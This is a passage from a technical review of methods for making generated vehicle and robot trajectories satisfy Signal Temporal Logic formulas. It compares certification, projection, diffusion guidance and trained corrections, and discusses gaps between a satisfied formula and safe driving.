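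### How little of the latent space the boxes cover

Giacomarra and colleagues do not report the final sizes of their boxes, but even a generous guess gives tiny probabilities. They matched the number of latent coordinates to the length of the trajectories, which was 24 steps for the GAN in the maze. A box centred at the origin and extending 0.1 in each direction holds about 8% of the probability along one coordinate. Over 24 coordinates it holds

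$$0.0797^{24}\approx 4\times 10^{-27}$$

of the total. Any other box of that size holds less, so 20 of them together hold less than $10^{-25}$, whereas satisfying latent inputs make up 8% of the total in the maze. Covering half of the latent distribution with one box would require it to extend about 2.2 in each direction.

The certified model therefore samples from up to 20 small neighbourhoods and leaves out nearly all the other satisfying trajectories. It keeps the relative likelihood of latent inputs inside the boxes, but the boxes may not represent the other satisfying trajectories well. Trajectories within one box may be very similar, since no latent coordinate can vary by more than 0.2.

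Giacomarra and colleagues compare the log-likelihood of latent inputs, summed over 200 samples, as evidence that the certified samples represent the original model. In the maze, the total was −7,063 for certified samples, −6,729 for original samples that satisfied the formula, and −8,956 for guided samples. In the city, it was −9,469 for certified samples and −14,153 for guided samples. Unrestricted gradient searches can therefore end at latent inputs the generator would hardly ever receive. However, these totals do not measure variety, since 200 identical copies of the most likely latent input would get the highest possible total.

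The number of latent coordinates largely determines whether better coverage is possible. Covering 99% of the latent distribution with boxes of the same size would take about 790 boxes with two coordinates and about $10^{37}$ with 24. An engineer who wants to certify most of a generator's output should therefore give it very few latent inputs, or train it so that much larger boxes satisfy the formula.

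### Certification compared with redrawing

Redrawing and certification both ensure that every trajectory satisfies the formula, but redrawing keeps the full variety of satisfying trajectories. It also works in any scene, while each certificate applies only to the scene used in the proof.

Once the certified boxes existed, producing 200 satisfying trajectories from them with a GAN took about half a second, compared with about 3 seconds by redrawing. Guidance took about 20 minutes because every sample needed its own search. However, each verification step needed to certify the boxes took about 2 minutes for a GAN and 120 minutes for a diffusion model. Growing 20 boxes until each extended 0.1 in every direction would take about 400 steps for a GAN, or 13 hours without parallel computing. Certification would then save time over redrawing only after nearly 4 million trajectories from the same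 starting position.

A more important advantage is that every certified draw succeeds, so the planner never runs out of time looking for a satisfying trajectory. In a fixed scene, however, the engineer can get the same advantage more simply by generating trajectories in advance, checking each one and storing those that pass. At the speeds above, a library of 200 takes 3 seconds to build, and it will probably contain more varied trajectories than 20 small boxes.

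Certification is more useful when another program chooses the latent input. For example, a planner could search a certified box of latent inputs for the most comfortable path without checking the formula at each step of the search. A library of stored trajectories would limit the planner to a finite set of paths, whereas the box gives it a continuous range.

A proof would also be more valuable if it covered a range of scenes, which Giacomarra and colleagues name as future work. One could fix a single latent input and let the starting position vary inside the box, which would have only two dimensions for motion in a plane. If the proof succeeded, the planner would have at least one satisfying trajectory for every starting position in the range, which neither redrawing nor a library for one scene can guarantee in advance. The planner could still redraw from the full generator for variety and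 use the certified latent input if time ran out.

### The size of GAN that current tools can verify

Research on systems that steer by camera gives some idea of how far verification can scale. In that work, a GAN replaces the camera, using the vehicle's state and a latent input to generate an image for the controller. One of the competition benchmarks described by Ladner and colleagues uses such a GAN, with four latent inputs and images of 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. The verifier has to prove that a second network, given the generated image, estimates a distance close to the one the generator received. Each test restricts the distance and the latent inputs to small ranges. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, is based on auto_LiRPA, the library that Giacomarra and colleagues used.

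Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, verified a complete braking system with a GAN of 430,000 parameters. The car starts up to 60 metres from an obstacle at up to 30 metres per second and has to stop before reaching it. The controller updates the brakes 20 times per second for about 12 seconds, so a proof has to cover up to 238 passes through the GAN and the controller. Akinwande and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells and used simulation to search each one for a failure. They then tried to prove the remaining cells safe, using slower methods where the faster ones failed.

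| Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |

Most of the failures are unavoidable, because in this model even full braking, at 7.93 metres per second squared, cannot stop the car in time from about 32% of the starting states. The new method took less than 10 GPU-hours on the cells already proved safe by the earlier method, but about 1,030 on the cells left undecided. The last few cells can therefore take up most of the computing time for a complete proof.

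A larger GAN for colour images, with 3.86 million parameters, did not fit in the memory of an H100 data-centre GPU. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a 29,000-parameter model whose latent inputs represent physical conditions such as lighting. The smaller model reproduced the simulated camera images more accurately, and with it they decided over 80% of the cells in 550 GPU-hours. All these proofs apply to a system in which a network replaces the camera, and none relates that network to a real camera.

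Geng and colleagues removed the latent input. A verifier has to allow for every latent value in the chosen range, including combinations that produce images the real camera would never record, and the resulting error grows with each time step. On four control tasks, their model without a latent input gave robustness bounds 1.9 to 69 times narrower than a GAN's. In a task with a four-dimensional state, choosing to split cells along the dimension that most affected the controller's actions reduced the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18% within the same time limit.

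A trajectory GAN needs its latent input to produce varied trajectories, though that input could consist of a few physically meaningful variables, such as a preferred speed. In other respects it should be easier to verify than the braking system, because it outputs a few dozen numbers instead of an image and produces the whole trajectory in a single pass. If the scene is fixed, the verifier can also treat the output of any layers that process only the map as constant. A proof for many scenes would have to include those layers and define which maps it covers, for example every position of a parked van within a certain area.

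### Correcting a trajectory

Instead of discarding a trajectory that violates the formula, a program can change it. Projection replaces it with the nearest trajectory that satisfies the formula, usually with a small margin $\delta$:

$$\min_{s'}\;\lVert s'-s\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \rho(s')\ge\delta$$

This enforces the formula as a hard constraint if the solver finds a solution. If the formula requires the car always to stay within a straight lane, the satisfying positions form a convex set, and standard solvers can reliably find the nearest satisfying trajectory. An obstacle makes the problem harder because the car can pass on different sides. If the program treats the obstacle as a square, the car has to be beyond one of its four sides at each step. Over 12 steps, this gives $4^{12}$, or nearly 17 million, combinations. Solvers can rule out many of them at once, but how long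 they take is hard to predict.

The corrected trajectory must also be one that the vehicle can follow. Moving one position out of a forbidden area can leave a sharp kink that no car could follow. Adding the unicycle model to the constraints prevents this, but makes the problem nonconvex even in a straight lane.

Projection and redrawing also give different distributions. Redrawing replaces a violating trajectory with an ordinary satisfying one, whereas projection causes the clustering at the boundary that Upreti and Belle observed. Projection is more useful when satisfying trajectories are so rare that redrawing would take too long.

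A less exact method improves the trajectory by a fixed number of gradient steps. Before they developed STL-GAN, Li, Rosman and colleagues, in *Differentiable Logic Layer for Rule Guided Trajectory Prediction*, added such a layer to a vehicle predictor. The layer starts from the predictor's speeds and steering rates $a^0$ and repeats the update

$$a^{i}=a^{i-1}+\eta\,\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial a^{i-1}}$$

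15 times, where $\eta$ is the step size. After each update, the unicycle model recomputes the path. Their formula requires the car to stay near the lane centre and close to the original prediction and, if no stop area lies within 30 metres, to keep roughly its current speed.

This is a soft constraint, because 15 steps may not be enough to make the robustness positive. If the original prediction goes far outside the lane, there may be no path close to both the prediction and the lane centre. The best possible robustness is then negative, and more steps would not help. The layer outputs the final robustness along with the path, so a planner could reject a failed correction.

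The formula can change during training. Li, Rosman and colleagues differentiated through all 15 updates to adjust limits, such as the permitted distance from the lane centre, so that they fit recorded driving. In one example, a driver was changing lanes, and the original limit of 0.1 metres pulled the prediction back towards the old lane. Training raised the limit to 1.32 metres, which allowed the lane change. This helps prediction, but a planner with a fixed safety rule needs to check its trajectories against the original limits.

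On nuScenes, the layer reduced the mean average error by 5.3% and the mean final error by 6%. The largest errors fell by 11% and 27%, but each of these two figures depends on very few trajectories. Some accurate predictions became slightly worse when the real driver didn't fully follow the rules. The paper does not report a satisfaction rate for these results.

Correcting a prediction helps only if the constraints match what the driver will do. *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (Li, Balaci and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated traffic. Its method forms each prediction as a weighted average of training trajectories and can add constraints based on STL formulas learned from the data, such as one that describes a left turn. The table gives the mean squared distance between the real path and the closest of 12 predictions.

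| Constraints | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Based on which predicates the real future path satisfied | 0.20 |
| Based on a model's estimate of those predicates | 0.48 |

The second row uses information that no predictor would have in practice, so it shows the potential benefit of perfect constraints. With estimated constraints, the predictions were worse than with no constraints.

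These constraints are also soft, because slack variables allow the solver to violate any of them with a penalty. Each constraint concerns one predicate at one time step, not the whole formula. Averaging trajectories can also create violations, because the average of a path that passes an obstacle on the left and one that passes it on the right may go through the obstacle. As with the gradient layer, a planner that used this method would have to evaluate the exact formula on the corrected trajectory before following it.

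## Steering the sampler instead of retraining the generator

Training with a robustness penalty builds one formula into a generator's weights, so if an engineer later wants cars to stay 3 metres from obstacles instead of 2, the generator needs retraining. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged and applies the formula while the model produces each trajectory. It suits diffusion and flow-matching models because they build a trajectory in many small steps, and guidance can adjust the trajectory between steps. A GAN produces its trajectory in a single pass, so guidance can change only the latent input, which is the approach Giacomarra and colleagues took.

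### How a robustness gradient enters the sampling steps

Training a diffusion model starts by mixing a recorded trajectory $s$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$s^k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,s+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, where almost nothing of the recording remains. A network receives $s^k$ and $k$ and learns to predict the noise. To generate a trajectory, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. A guided sampler also moves the trajectory up the gradient of its robustness:

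$$s^{k-1}=\mu_\theta(s^k,k)+\lambda\,\nabla\rho+\sigma_k\,\epsilon_k$$

Here $\mu_\theta$ is the network's slightly cleaner version of the trajectory, $\lambda$ is the strength of the guidance, and $\sigma_k\epsilon_k$ is fresh noise. Suppose a step places a car 1.6 metres from the lane centre when the limit is 1.5. The robustness is −0.1 and rises by 1 for every metre the car moves towards the centre. With $\lambda=0.2$, guidance moves the car to 1.4 metres. The next denoising step may move it back out if most recorded cars drove that far from the centre.

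Flow matching replaces the gradual addition of noise with a straight line from a noise sample $s_0$ to a recorded trajectory $s_1$. The network receives a point on the line, $(1-t)s_0+t s_1$, and learns to predict the direction $s_1-s_0$. Generation starts from noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, and a program can add a robustness gradient to these steps in the same way.

The effect of guidance on the distribution is easiest to see in an ideal case. Denoising moves a sample towards higher probability, following the gradient of $\log p(s)$. Adding $w$ times the gradient of robustness gives the gradient of $\log p(s)+w\rho(s)$, so the sampler should produce trajectories with probability proportional to

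$$p(s)\,e^{w\rho(s)}$$

Real samplers only approximate this, because they must estimate robustness from an unfinished trajectory. With $w=5$ per metre, guidance reduces the likelihood of a path that violates the formula by 1 metre, relative to a path exactly at the limit, to less than 1% of its original value. For a violation of 10 centimetres, it reduces this relative likelihood only to 61%. Guidance is therefore a soft constraint and, like the robustness penalty, has little effect on small violations.

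The same expression also reweights trajectories that already satisfy the formula. An extra half metre of margin makes a path about 12 times as likely relative to the data. Strong guidance could therefore remove nearly all close passes, even if the formula allows them and real drivers make them. Capping the robustness at a small positive margin would prevent this.

### Guidance and a trained correction on the same data

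In *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic*, Yue Meng and Chuchu Fan tested both approaches on nuScenes. Their formula has adjustable limits on speed, distance to other cars, lane position and heading, and covers keeping the lane and changing lanes to the left or right. For each recording, they set the limits so that the recorded path just met them. Every recording therefore satisfies its own formula, which removes the conflict in STL-GAN between copying the data and obeying the rule. But a driver who was speeding gets a higher speed limit, so the formulas describe how people drove rather than how they should drive.

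Each recording shows only one future, so Meng and Fan used trajectory optimisation to create 64 paths for each manoeuvre in each scene. They trained a diffusion model on these paths, then trained a second network, RefineNet, to correct the controls whenever the diffusion model's trajectory violates the formula. They trained one version of RefineNet with the loss $\max(0,\,0.5-\rho)$, which penalises robustness $\rho$ below a margin of 0.5, and another to produce diverse trajectories that satisfy the formula.

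| Method | Satisfaction rate | Scenes with at least one satisfying trajectory | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model alone | 5.0% | 54.8% | 0.081 |
| Diffusion model, guided at all 100 steps | 26.7% | 83.3% | 13.582 |
| RefineNet trained with the penalty | 57.3% | 81.7% | 0.174 |
| RefineNet trained for variety | 44.2% | 78.2% | 0.174 |
| RefineNet trained for variety, guided at the last five steps | 54.4% | 84.0% | 0.786 |
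| Trajectory optimisation, no generator | 74.6% | 96.1% | 36.205 |

With training on the optimised examples alone, the diffusion model satisfied the formula only 5% of the time. Full guidance raised this to 27%, while the penalised correction reached 57% and ran 78 times faster. The guided baseline is Meng and Fan's own adaptation of an earlier method, CTG, so a better-tuned version might narrow the gap.

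Guidance had a larger effect on variety. The satisfying trajectories covered an average area of 17.0 with the penalised RefineNet, 20.3 with the version trained for variety, and 33.5 when that version also used guidance. Meng and Fan did not combine guidance with the penalised version, though that combination might have given the highest satisfaction rate.

The baseline closest to a penalised GAN is the variational autoencoder trained with a rule-violation loss, since it also produces a trajectory in one pass. On nuScenes, the loss raised the satisfaction rate from 1.8% to 33.5% without slowing generation. In a second test, where a person had to walk to a goal without hitting a robot, the autoencoder satisfied the formula 96.6% of the time and took 2 milliseconds, while the guided diffusion model satisfied it 92.1% of the time and took 1.85 seconds. However, the autoencoder's satisfying trajectories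 covered only about a third as much area as the diffusion model's. STL-GAN's penalty reduced variety in the same way.

Meng and Fan also used the model to drive a simulated vehicle through 26 difficult scenes. Every half second, the model generated 64 trajectories and the vehicle carried out the first action of the most robust one. Guidance at the last five steps raised the satisfaction rate from 45% to 76% and reduced the runs that ended in a collision from five to two. Each decision took 0.38 seconds, fast enough for the half-second cycle, whereas guidance at every step took 9.3 seconds.

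### Formulas as inputs to the network

A network can also take the formula as an input, so that one set of weights works for many formulas. In *TeLoGraF*, Meng and Fan (2025) trained flow-matching and diffusion models this way on 200,000 formulas for five simulated robots. The formulas required a robot to reach one or several goals, sometimes in a fixed order, while avoiding obstacles.

Their encoder treats the formula's syntax tree as a graph. Each node has eight numbers, including the operator type, its time interval, and the position and size of any object it refers to. The encoder passes information from each node to its parent, then combines the nodes into a list of 256 numbers. The flow model receives this list and the robot's starting state. The encoder does not depend on flow matching, so a GAN's generator could take the same input, though Meng and Fan did not try this.

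For a simulated car, the flow model satisfied 97% of the training formulas but only 45% of new ones. These figures count a formula as satisfied if the best of 1,024 trajectories satisfies it. Formulas with several goals or a required order were the hardest. Another test repeated parts of a formula without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "A and B" with "A and B and B". The satisfaction rate fell as repetitions increased. Exact robustness is the same for both versions, so the repetition would not affect guidance with an exact gradient.

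Meng and Fan also compared their models with two methods that guide a diffusion model. The models with formula inputs did better in most settings, which Meng and Fan take as evidence for including STL in training. The results were close in the two maze tasks, perhaps because the walls left few possible routes.

Results for the best of 1,024 trajectories don't show how reliable a single trajectory is. In *Vision-TL-Action*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured both single-trajectory and best-of-1,024 performance for a version that takes images of the objects as input and for a baseline that, like TeLoGraF, receives their exact positions.

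| Task and input | One trajectory | Best of 16 | Best of 64 | Best of 256 | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, exact positions | 4.7% | 30.2% | 41.9% | 52.3% | 59.1% |
| Robot arm, images | 3.4% | 22.7% | 39.1% | 52.9% | 67.5% |
| Maze, exact positions | 61.5% | 89.1% | 93.8% | 96.9% | – |
| Maze, images | 43.8% | 85.9% | 91.2% | 96.4% | – |

If every robot-arm task had the same 4.7% satisfaction rate, 64 trajectories would include a satisfying one 95% of the time. The measured figure is 42%, so many tasks must have rates far below the average, which makes redrawing slow on those tasks. Redrawing would also require evaluating the formula with exact object positions, which a robot that relies on images doesn't have. Liu, Zheng and colleagues therefore describe the best-of-many figure as a measure of coverage, not of how the system would perform in use.

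### New rules for an existing model

Guidance is most clearly useful when the model was trained without the rule. Many robot policies output only actions, such as arm movements, so they give no states on which to evaluate a formula. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, solved this by training a separate world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Repeating the prediction gives a state trajectory for a series of actions. At each denoising step, the sampler backpropagates the robustness gradient through the world model and adds it to the actions. After denoising, a few extra gradient steps improve the actions further.

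In the experiment, a simulated robot arm had to drop a can into a box while always keeping the can within 5 degrees of upright. The table shows results from 50 runs of each method. "Sample and rank" means generating several action sequences and choosing the most robust.

| Method | Average tilt | Runs that violated the rule | Runs that completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 8.51° | 84% | 100% |
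| Sample and rank | 8.42° | 82% | 98% |
| Guidance | 1.93° | 4% | 100% |

Choosing among samples barely helped, probably because few of them kept the can upright. The gradient could change the movement itself, so a good sample did not have to appear by chance. With two violations in 50 runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 12% (95% confidence), and the test covers only one task and one formula.

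This formula also suits the method because an "always" holds over a whole run if it holds in each short stretch the policy plans, whereas an "eventually" might depend on an event long after the current plan ends. Zoellner and colleagues name such long requirements as a limitation of most STL guidance. The guidance strength also has to suit the formula's units. Their predicate compares cosines, so a can tilted by 8.5 degrees has a robustness of only −0.007.

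Engineers who test self-driving cars need new rules even more often, since each test may call for a different kind of danger. *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic* describes STRELGen, which generates the movements of all the road users in a traffic scene together. Its logic extends STL with spatial operators, such as "surrounded by", that can refer to road users of a given type, so a formula doesn't have to list every combination of cars and pedestrians separately, as it would in STL.

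STRELGen changes only the diffusion model's initial noise $z$. With a deterministic sampler $G$, it climbs the gradient of

$$\rho(G(z))-\frac{c}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

The second term, with weight $c$, discourages the search from moving to unlikely noise values, which can give unrealistic scenes.

The penalty only partly solves this problem because it pulls $z$ towards zero, which is the most probable point of the Gaussian but not a typical draw. With 100 latent coordinates, for example, nearly all random draws have a length between 8 and 12. The paper's assessment of realism relies mainly on visual inspection of the generated scenes.

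The three test formulas described dangerous situations, such as a fast vehicle coming close to a moving pedestrian or cyclist. Guidance raised the share of scenes that satisfied them from 13.6% to 100%. The number of scenes with a vehicle within 0.9 metres of another road user rose from 5 to 31 out of 90. But the algorithm restarts from new noise whenever a search fails, so every scene it returns is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. The paper doesn't report how many restarts this took. At a rate of 13.6%, redrawing scenes without guidance would take about seven attempts on average, so the search may save little time on these formulas, though it would help more with rarer dangers.

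Guidance can also coordinate robots with different tasks. In Eappen, Xiong and colleagues (2026), *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion*, a diffusion model learns from 10,000 trajectories of one robot. During planning, it generates trajectories for all the robots together, and each robot can have its own formula. The robustness gradient steers them towards their goals. In roughly the last fifth of the 256 denoising steps, a second gradient favours plans that the robots can follow while avoiding each other. (Earlier trajectories are mostly noise, so simulating them would waste time.)

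Guidance alone was not reliable enough. Eappen and colleagues cite success rates of 50–80% for earlier guided planners with a single robot. Their method checks exact robustness after sampling and redraws failed plans up to 40 times, with eight candidates each time. A run counted as successful only if every robot met its formula and none collided. With 32 robots, the method succeeded in at least 84% of runs, while planning for each robot separately with a conventional solver averaged 64%. Most of the remaining failures were collisions, because the check covers the planned paths and not how the robots follow them. At 128 robots, only 42% stayed free of collisions.

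### Choosing between training and guidance

Training makes sense when the same formula will apply many times. Eappen and colleagues report that their guided method takes about 1 second per plan, while an earlier planner trained on a single formula takes less than 0.1 seconds. The earlier planner needs several hours of retraining for each new formula. If retraining takes three hours and saves 0.9 seconds per plan, the time saved equals the retraining time after 12,000 plans. A car that replans ten times per second would reach that number in 20 minutes, while a warehouse robot that receives a new task every few minutes might never reach it for any one formula.

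Training also lets the network adapt the whole trajectory to the rule, for example by learning to change lanes well before a parked van. Guidance instead starts from what the model would have produced and changes it step by step. If few trajectories in the data satisfy the rule, weak guidance leaves the output close to trajectories that violate it, and strong guidance pushes the output away from the data. Meng and Fan raise the problem with weak guidance in *TeLoGraF*, and STRELGen penalizes unlikely noise to address the problem with strong guidance.

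Guidance is useful because nobody can train for every rule in advance. A household robot's owner may want the dishes spaced far apart today and stacked tightly tomorrow. Training on encoded formulas offers some of the same flexibility, but its success rate on new formulas was only 45%, even with 1,024 attempts. Guidance has limits too, because the training data must cover the places the new formula refers to. Eappen and colleagues placed their new goals anywhere within the 4-by-4 area covered by the training trajectories, but not outside it.

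Research on training continues outside GANs. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* adds a logical loss to transformers that generate states and actions one element at a time. It first converts the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress through conditions such as "goal not yet reached", "goal reached" and "hazard entered". The network assigns a probability to each possible next element, which makes it possible to estimate how likely the automaton is to finish in an acceptable condition. The total loss is

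$$L=\alpha L_\varphi+(1-\alpha)L_{\mathcal D}$$

where $L_\varphi$ penalises a low probability of satisfying the formula, $L_{\mathcal D}$ measures how badly the network predicts the recorded data, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. As with STL-GAN, one term copies the data and the other enforces the rule. In navigation tasks, the logical loss improved satisfaction while the policies' rewards remained competitive. The method does not restrict the output after training, so a program could still add guidance or a final check.

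The two approaches also work well together. On nuScenes, adding brief guidance to a trained correction produced the most varied trajectories that satisfied the specification of any learned method, in one seventeenth of the time full guidance took.

### GANs in current work on trajectories

GANs are no longer the usual choice in new research that combines trajectory generation with temporal logic. The recent systems described above all use diffusion, flow matching or transformers. Their main comparisons do not include a GAN, so there is little direct evidence that diffusion models satisfy STL formulas more often than a GAN trained with the same data and penalty. *Diverse Controllable Diffusion Policy with Signal Temporal Logic* still lists GANs among the established ways to generate varied trajectories. This sample of papers is too small to tell how many vehicles or simulators still use GANs.

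The GAN's main practical advantage is speed, but newer models have reduced that advantage. In *TeLoGraF*, cutting the number of flow steps from 100 to 10 did not lower the satisfaction rate, though cutting it to two lowered the rate for new formulas from 45% to 34%. A single-pass generator is still much easier to verify, which is one reason GANs remain useful in certification work.

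## What a satisfied formula leaves open

Suppose a program returns only the generated trajectories with positive robustness. All of them satisfy the formula, but a car given one could still hit a pedestrian. The formula may not express what the engineer meant, and the program checks it only at sampled times. The predicates may use wrong information, and the car may not follow the trajectory exactly.

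### When the formula misses the intention

The stop-area rule in STL-GAN is presumably meant to make cars slow down before a crossing, but it uses only the distance at the start. A car that starts 12 metres away can drive over the crossing at 10 metres per second and still give this part of the rule a robustness of 2. A car that starts 9 metres away has to drive so slowly that it cannot reach the crossing within the six seconds. Li and colleagues also count traffic lights as stop areas, whatever the colour, so a driver who starts 9 metres from a green light and drives through it at normal speed breaks the rule. So although 80.4% of the training trajectories satisfy the rule, this figure does not measure the share of drivers who slowed down when they should have.

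Measuring the distance again at every step would not be enough. The car that starts 12 metres away would come within 10 metres after 0.2 seconds and would then have to be driving below 1 metre per second, which no real car could manage. A better rule relates the speed to the remaining distance. A car that brakes at 3 metres per second squared needs $v^2/6$ metres to stop, so the rule could be

$$\Box_{[0,6]}\left(6\,d_{\text{stop}}-v^2>0\;\vee\;1-|v|>0\right)$$

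with $d_{\text{stop}}$ measured at each step. The car must either be able to stop before the crossing or be driving slowly. This allows up to 8.5 metres per second at 12 metres and 7.3 at 9 metres, and a slow car may drive over the crossing. The rule still takes no account of whether anyone is on it.

An "if–then" rule is satisfied whenever its condition is false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated cars come close enough to a crossing that they have to slow down, and 40 of them don't. The satisfaction rate is 96%, although only 20% of the cars that had to slow down did so. Engineers should therefore also report how often the condition was true and the satisfaction rate in those cases.

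A rule that only forbids things has a similar weakness, because a car can satisfy it by standing still. In the parked van example, the car starts 6.2 metres from the van and must always stay more than 2 metres away. If the car never moves, this requirement has a robustness of 4.2, compared with 0.7 for the path that passes the van. A planner that chooses the most robust path would therefore keep the car still. Adding a requirement to get past the van, $\Diamond_{[0,4]}(x-6>0)$, fixes this.

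| Path | Avoid the van | Get past the van | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 4.2 | −6 | −6 |
| Passes on the left | 0.7 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Keeps to the lane centre | −0.5 | 6 | −0.5 |

The "until" in the original specification has the same effect, since it also requires the car to pass the van. But a requirement to reach something can be wrong too. If an oncoming car blocks the way for five seconds, the car should wait, even though waiting violates the formula.

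Such gaps are hard to notice. According to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), engineers write requirements in ordinary language and then translate them into formulas by hand. Language models can help, but they make mistakes, so a person has to check the result.

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 participants the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and an STL specification. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some satisfying plan would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. On average, they chose correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. They were usually right when the specification guaranteed a win and usually wrong when it allowed a losing plan. Presenting the formula in English or as a decision tree made no significant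 difference. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

Most participants had no such background and all were new to the task, so professional reviewers may do better. The direction of the errors is still worrying, because a generator may produce any trajectory that satisfies the formula, including ones the reviewer didn't think of. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking after they found one winning plan. They suggest, but have not tested, showing example plans next to the formula. An engineer with a trajectory generator could easily do this by sampling a few hundred satisfying trajectories and looking for any that are unacceptable.

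### Violations between time steps

As in the crate example, a fast car can cross a forbidden circle between two sampled states and still satisfy the formula. A car can also pass through a goal region between two sampled states and be marked as failing an "eventually" requirement that its motion met. Chevallier and colleagues note that the same motion can satisfy or violate the same formula depending on the sampling times.

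A limit on speed makes it possible to guarantee what happens between the samples. If the car never exceeds speed $V$ and the samples are $\Delta t$ apart, every moment is within $\Delta t/2$ of a sample. The car is then at most $V\Delta t/2$ from a position that the program has checked. If the predicate is a clearance in metres, its value cannot fall by more than this distance, so an "always" holds at every moment if its robustness at the samples is greater than

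$$\frac{V\,\Delta t}{2}$$

At 15 metres per second with half-second steps, this margin is 3.75 metres. To guarantee 2 metres of clearance, the car would need 5.75 metres at every sample, which is impossible on most streets. With steps of 0.025 seconds, the margin falls to 19 centimetres.

Using both neighbouring samples gives a tighter bound. If the car can travel at most 7.5 metres between two samples that are 7.4 metres apart, its path lies within an ellipse whose foci are the two samples, so it stays within 0.61 metres of the straight line between them. A program can therefore check the clearance along that line and require a margin of 0.61 metres instead of 3.75.

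Sampling can also lose the order of events. *AP-observation Automata for Abstraction-based Verification of Continuous-time Systems (Extended Version)* (2025) recommends a time step too short for the system to travel from one region's boundary to another's. If two boundaries are 3 metres apart, a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs steps shorter than 0.2 seconds.

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas generalized the margin argument using a function that bounds how far a signal can move between samples. *Synchronous Signal Temporal Logic for Decidable Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) objects that the approach requires strong assumptions about the signal's smoothness. A large margin also rules out acceptable paths, such as those through narrow gaps.

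Recent work on trajectory optimisation avoids most of this loss by evaluating the formula along the whole motion. Uzun and Açıkmeşe (2026), in *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization*, add a variable $\xi$ to the equations of motion that accumulates any violation of a predicate $g$:

$$\dot\xi=\min(0,\,g(s))^2,\qquad \xi(0)=0$$

If $\xi$ is still zero at the end, the predicate never became negative, even briefly. In one example, a simplified drone model has to fly around two forbidden regions, each 3 metres wide. The optimiser adjusts its state at only six moments, 1.4 seconds apart. At its maximum speed of 6 metres per second, the drone could cover 8.4 metres between two consecutive moments, but the optimised path stays clear of both regions throughout. In another example, the drone has to visit three regions with a radius of half a metre, and the visits can fall between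 the chosen moments, which are 2 seconds apart.

The result is only as accurate as the numerical integration. A 1-centimetre violation that lasts a tenth of a second adds only 0.00001 to $\xi$, which an optimiser might treat as zero. The paper's full robustness score for continuous time also contains a small approximation, and Uzun and Açıkmeşe recommend a small buffer for critical requirements such as avoiding obstacles. *Smooth and Exact Parameterization of Continuous-time Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) presents a second method, which avoids that approximation by evaluating the formula at the intermediate points the integration already computes. Both methods optimise one trajectory at a time and don't train a generator.

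A generator such as STL-GAN could still use the same idea. Its network outputs twelve pairs of controls, and the unicycle model could calculate 20 positions for each pair instead of one. The network would stay the same size, and the program would check the formula every 0.025 seconds.

### Errors in maps, detections and predictions

The robustness calculation is exact, but its inputs may be wrong. Li and colleagues' rule takes the lane centre and stop areas from the detailed maps in nuScenes. If roadworks have moved the lane by a metre since the survey, a path with a robustness of 0.5 in the mapped lane may be half a metre outside the real one. The generator and the final check would normally use the same map, so neither the check nor a certificate based on that map would find the error.

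If the measured margin is larger than the largest possible error, the path satisfies the requirement. Suppose the true position of the van may differ from the detected one by up to 0.5 metres. With a measured margin of 0.7, the true margin is between 0.2 and 1.2, so the car is far enough away. If the error may be as large as 1 metre, the true margin is between −0.3 and 1.7, and the program cannot determine whether the path satisfies the requirement. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (Das, Monir and colleagues, 2026) mentions several methods that monitor STL formulas on uncertain signals in this way. These methods need to be given the range of possible errors in advance.

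No margin protects against an object that the detector misses, because the formula contains no predicate for it. Choosing the most robust path can even bring the trajectory closer to that object. If vans stand on both sides of the street and the detector finds only the left one, the path with the most clearance from that van moves to the right, towards the undetected one.

Predictions of other people's movements become less certain with time. Suppose a planner predicts that a pedestrian will remain at the kerb. If that person can walk at 1.5 metres per second, they could be 3 metres from the predicted position after two seconds and 9 metres away after six. The formula could include a growing margin,

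$$\Box_{[0,6]}\left(d_{\text{ped}}-2-1.5\,t>0\right)$$

where $d_{\text{ped}}$ is the distance to the predicted position and $t$ is the time in seconds. Hardly any path along a normal street would satisfy this for six seconds. A planner that updates its path twice a second could apply the growing margin only for as long as the car needs to stop, and leave later conflicts to later plans.

### From the planned path to the driven one

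A real car deviates from its planned path because of wind, slippery roads, delays and imperfect steering. Das and colleagues proved a theorem that compares this deviation with robustness. If every predicate has bounded slope, there is a constant $L$ such that for any two trajectories $s$ and $s'$,

$$|\rho(s)-\rho(s')|\;\le\;L\,\max_t\lVert s_t-s'_t\rVert$$

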